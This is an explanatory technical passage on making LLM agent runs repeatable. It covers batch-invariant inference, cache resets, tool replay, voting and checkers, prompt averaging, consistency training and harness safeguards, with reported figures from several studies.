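Batch-invariant software adds numbers in the same order however many requests a server handles together, which removes the rounding differences caused by changing batch sizes. When Thinking Machines used it to generate 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman, all were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 42 seconds with it and 26 without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown for the serving program SGLang, but recommends the batch-invariant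 mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

The slowdown arises because the fastest order of addition depends on the batch size. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the size constant instead. It processes each prompt separately, then generates the answers in a batch that always has 256 places, filling any empty ones with padding. *BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) lets requests share a batch while processing prompts as well as while generating answers, but fixes the batch's dimensions and the protected request's place in it.

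| System | Workload | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | 1,000 short answers | 62% |
| SGLang | 256 requests of three different lengths | 34% on average |
| Batch-invariant mode of vLLM | One token for each of 32 requests | 356% |
| CoRun | One token for each of 32 requests | 68% |
| BlockLock | Eight standard benchmarks | 0.5–0.8% |

The workloads and baselines differ, so the table is not a ranking. For instance, BlockLock's baseline is ordinary PyTorch batching, not a specialised serving program.

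The slowdown also depends on the server's other users. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), a server produced 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests. Adding one request that needed batch-invariant arithmetic slowed the whole batch to about 415 tokens per second. CoRun, by contrast, is inefficient when few requests are active, because it wastes computation on padding. With only one active request, it was slower than batch-invariant software once the batch had more than 64 places.

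None of these methods guarantees the same output across different hardware, software versions or number formats. Switching between two 16-bit formats, as Du and colleagues did, can still change many answers.

Most of the evidence comes from single answers. CoRun's repeatability test used 32 prompts per model and at most eight tokens of output. Qi and colleagues found that changing the other requests in a batch altered 2 of 188 function calls. If every call in an agent's run had this 1% risk independently, about 10% of ten-call runs and 41% of 50-call runs would contain at least one altered call. This extrapolation from two events is rough, but it suggests that fixed arithmetic matters more for long tasks.

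Repeatable runs don't require temperature 0. SGLang can draw tokens at random and still repeat the draw, because it computes the randomness from a seed that the user supplies. It adds noise to each token's raw score and picks the token with the highest total:

```
pick the token i with the largest  z_i / T + g_i
g_i = −log(−log(u_i))
```

Here u_i is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the seed. Over many seeds, this gives each token the same probability as ordinary sampling. A team could therefore run DeepSWE-preview at temperature 1.0 with ten published seeds and get ten different attempts, each repeatable if the tools and machines also behave the same way. This would avoid the large loss of solved tasks at temperature 0.

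### Controlling the cache

Prefix caching needs a separate remedy. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, switching off llama.cpp's store of whole conversations removed nearly all the differences between repeated runs and raised the average request time only from 0.290 to 0.305 seconds. Turning off all reuse of earlier results would have raised it to 0.871 seconds. Restarting the server, which also clears the cache, took 2.2 seconds.

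Some runs still depended on the tasks that came before them. Depending on the precision of the model's weights, 12 to 20 of the 80 runs differed from the uncached version under some task orders but not others. Overwriting the cache with a fixed text before every run removed this dependence, but Patodiya did not measure the overhead. Even then, cached and uncached runs often differed.

It also helps to check that a reset has worked. The llama.cpp command for erasing the cache reported success but left the contents in place, which Patodiya discovered from the server's count of reused tokens. Users of hosted models usually can't inspect or reset the cache.

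### Pinned versions and replay

A team can keep a copy of the model's weights, or at least request a dated version, and use fixed versions of the harness and its tools. This prevents updates from changing the results, but the agent's results still vary from run to run.

Replaying recorded tool responses removes another source of variation. Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls the real tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the tools are frozen. A controlled replay needs saved responses and a rule for any request that has none. The model's own variation remains even when the tools are frozen. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used simulated tools that always respond in the same way, and the agents still averaged only 0.87 and 0.69 on two measures of consistency.

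Developers also have to decide which parts of an agent's behavior should be the same on every run. When Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 synthetic data problems three times each, it made the same decision every time for 84% of the problems but used the same sequence of tools for only 26%. In one case, it decided to quarantine a record with a negative price in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a human in only one, a difference that comparing the final decisions would have missed.

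Replay can also turn a past failure into a test. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a trading agent that misread a request for about $1,000 of shares as 1,000 shares and sold about $190,000 worth. To test a fix, the paper's software returns the model's recorded first output but actually runs the new trading tool. If it replayed every step, the old result would come back whether or not the fix worked.

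The software repeated six recorded failures identically 20 times, and recording added about 23 microseconds per step. Chawla and Koul also made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. The tests caught every change that let the original unsafe action through, while a full replay caught none. However, Chawla and Koul built the six cases themselves and simulated the model, and each recording covers only one input. Hosted models are harder to replay because they can change, so *NovaFabric* (2026), another recording system, does not guarantee exact reproduction of their responses.

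Replay of this kind lets the developer reproduce a failure, but the deployed agent varies as much as before. For tasks that recur on a schedule, *Good to Go* (2026) also removes the model's variation from daily use. It records one successful run and turns its tool calls into a script with variables. Later runs don't need the model, but they repeat whatever choices it made in the recorded run.

### Combining several attempts

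A system can make several attempts and use a vote or a checker, such as a set of tests, to choose which answer to submit. The two methods affect the spread of results differently.

Suppose each attempt is correct with probability p, and a checker accepts correct solutions with probability t and wrong ones with probability f. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of success if the system submits a random accepted solution from N attempts and fails if the checker accepts none:

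```
a = t × p
s = t × p + f × (1 − p)
success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)
```

More attempts make it almost certain that the checker will accept a solution, but the success rate can't exceed the share of accepted solutions that are correct (a/s). If half of all attempts are correct (p = 0.5), and the checker accepts 90% of correct solutions (t = 0.9) and 30% of incorrect ones (f = 0.3), the limit is 75%, even though ten attempts would almost certainly include a correct solution.

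The next table shows the results of applying this checker to three independent attempts, compared with a majority vote between two possible answers. "Disagreement" is the chance that two repetitions of the whole procedure have different outcomes.

| Success, one attempt | Success, vote | Success, checker | Disagreement, one attempt | Disagreement, vote | Disagreement, checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
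| 10% | 3% | 18% | 18% | 5% | 30% |
| 30% | 22% | 48% | 42% | 34% | 50% |
| 70% | 78% | 86% | 42% | 34% | 25% |
| 90% | 97% | 96% | 18% | 5% | 8% |

Voting makes results more repeatable on all four tasks, but on the hard ones this is because the agent fails more consistently. The checker raises the success rate on all four tasks, but it makes results on the hard ones less repeatable because the agent now sometimes solves them.

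Experiments with coding agents mostly report averages. In *CWM* (2025), which presents an open coding model, a single attempt solved 53.9% of SWE-bench Verified. Voting for the most common patch raised this to 58.4%, and selecting a patch with the help of generated tests raised it to 65.8%. Voting counted only exact matches as the same patch, so correct patches that differed could split the vote. Selection with tests took more work, since agents had to write 40 tests for every task.

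A language model can also act as the checker. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used a language model to choose among attempts by three different models on the same benchmark. The attempts solved 76.1% of the tasks on average and the chosen ones solved 78.2%, while picking a successful attempt whenever there was one would have solved 84.4%. The gain over the best of the three models, which solved 76.8% on its own, was 1.4 points. If the outcomes differed on 10% of the tasks, the standard error of that gain would also be 1.4 points. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) also found limited or inconsistent gains from most ways of choosing among attempts.

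Checkers often make the same mistakes, so asking more judges can make the choice worse. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems were each judged correct by at least six of eight language models. That result comes from single-answer tests, but Iyengar's method for dividing a budget between attempts and checks also covers coding agents. The method uses a small pilot with known answers and came within 0.8 points of the best division, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in some setting.

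Extra attempts also multiply the cost. *SWE-Replay* (2026) reduces it by up to 17.4% by reusing parts of earlier attempts.

### Using or choosing among several prompts

Averaging over prompts makes a benchmark score less dependent on one wording. With K equivalent prompts and m runs of each, the variance of the average is

```
variance = σ_prompt² / K  +  σ_run² / (K × m)
```

In the experiment with 30 separators, GPT-4o's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.8 points across separators. Averaging over five randomly chosen separators would reduce the typical error in the accuracy estimate to about 4 points. It would not make the model more robust, and a user who chose the question mark would still get 33% accuracy. To help that user, the system would have to answer under several prompts and combine the answers, which has the same advantages and drawbacks as other forms of voting.

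A developer can choose the prompt with the highest worst-case score instead of the highest average. Suppose prompt A scores 82%, 80% and 48% on three phrasings of a user's request, and prompt B scores 70%, 69% and 68%. Prompt A's average is one point higher, but B is the safer choice if every user matters equally.

The same approach might have helped in the molecule experiment by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, where one of three tool descriptions made the models' use of tools much steadier across wordings. Choosing that description would lower the spread itself, but picking the best of three after seeing the results exaggerates the benefit. The choice therefore needs both a test on new wordings and repeated runs. If five prompts are equally good and each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, noise will make the lowest score about 1.7 points too low on average.

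A more informative prompt can also reduce variation by leaving fewer decisions open, though the evidence is mixed. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents reconstruct a circuit by experimenting with its pins. They attempted each of 18 tasks twice with guidance about the circuit's function and twice without it. The guidance reduced the average gap between a task's two scores from 15.4 to 11.0 points for GPT-6 Astra and from 16.0 to 7.1 for Claude Opus 5.5, but widened it for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3.1 Pro. With guidance, GPT-6 Astra passed both attempts on seven tasks instead of five, while Claude stayed at six despite its steadier scores.

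### Training for consistency

Training could also make a model respond alike to paraphrases. One approach penalises the model during training when two equivalent wordings, x and x′, lead to different predictions:

```
loss = task loss + λ × D(π(x), π(x′))
```

D measures the difference between the two sets of next-token probabilities, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Liu and Chu argue that current models learn each wording separately, so nothing guarantees that a model fits equivalent wordings equally well. This is a reason to expect consistency training to help. Their experiment with matched hidden states supports the argument, but it altered small models that were already trained, so it doesn't show how consistency training would affect an agent.

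The penalty is for disagreement between answers, so a model can avoid it by giving the same wrong answer to both wordings. The two wordings in each training pair must also mean the same thing. Training on flawed pairs, such as the one that turned a traveller's preference into a strict condition, would teach a model to ignore differences that matter to users.

### Checks and recovery steps

A check in the harness can correct a run that goes wrong for any reason, including a reworded prompt or a rounding error. If the check detects the problem in time, it can therefore improve both repeatability and robustness.

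There is good evidence that safeguards raise average scores, since both Mingbird's completion checks and Zhang and colleagues' fuller harness did so, but weaker evidence that they reduce the spread in scores. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the three models' scores were 5 points apart in the fuller harness and 3 points apart in the minimal one, so the added safeguards did not make the choice of model matter less.

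The design of a recovery step also affects results. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) describes a harness that can retry a problem and then has a model judge the attempts. When the judge could write its own answer, it often wrote a new, incorrect one. The harness therefore only lets the judge pick an existing attempt, and it shuffles the attempts so that their order can't favour one. This harness answers individual problems, so limiting the judge to existing attempts may not suit an agent that could combine two partly correct repairs.

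Limits inside the tools can make the worst outcomes less sensitive to the setup, even if the agent's behaviour varies as much as before. Chawla and Koul's repaired tools include a cap on refunds, a list of permitted email recipients and a block on deleting production files. These limits apply however the model arrived at its request. But the cap also stops legitimate large refunds, which then need a human decision.

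### Reasons to keep some variation

Retrying helps only if the attempts differ. In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview solved many more tasks in five attempts than in one, which five identical attempts could not have done. The same applies to a team. Sixteen agents earned more when they started their search in random places than when they all started at the centre.

Identical agents also make the same mistakes, and adding a different model only partly solves this. On mathematics problems, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. A second model is useful only if it does better on the tasks the first still fails.

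Variation can also reveal uncertainty. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) proposes treating disagreement between an agent's runs as a warning that the answer may be wrong. A system that always repeats its first answer can't give this warning. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, because an agent can make the same mistake every time.
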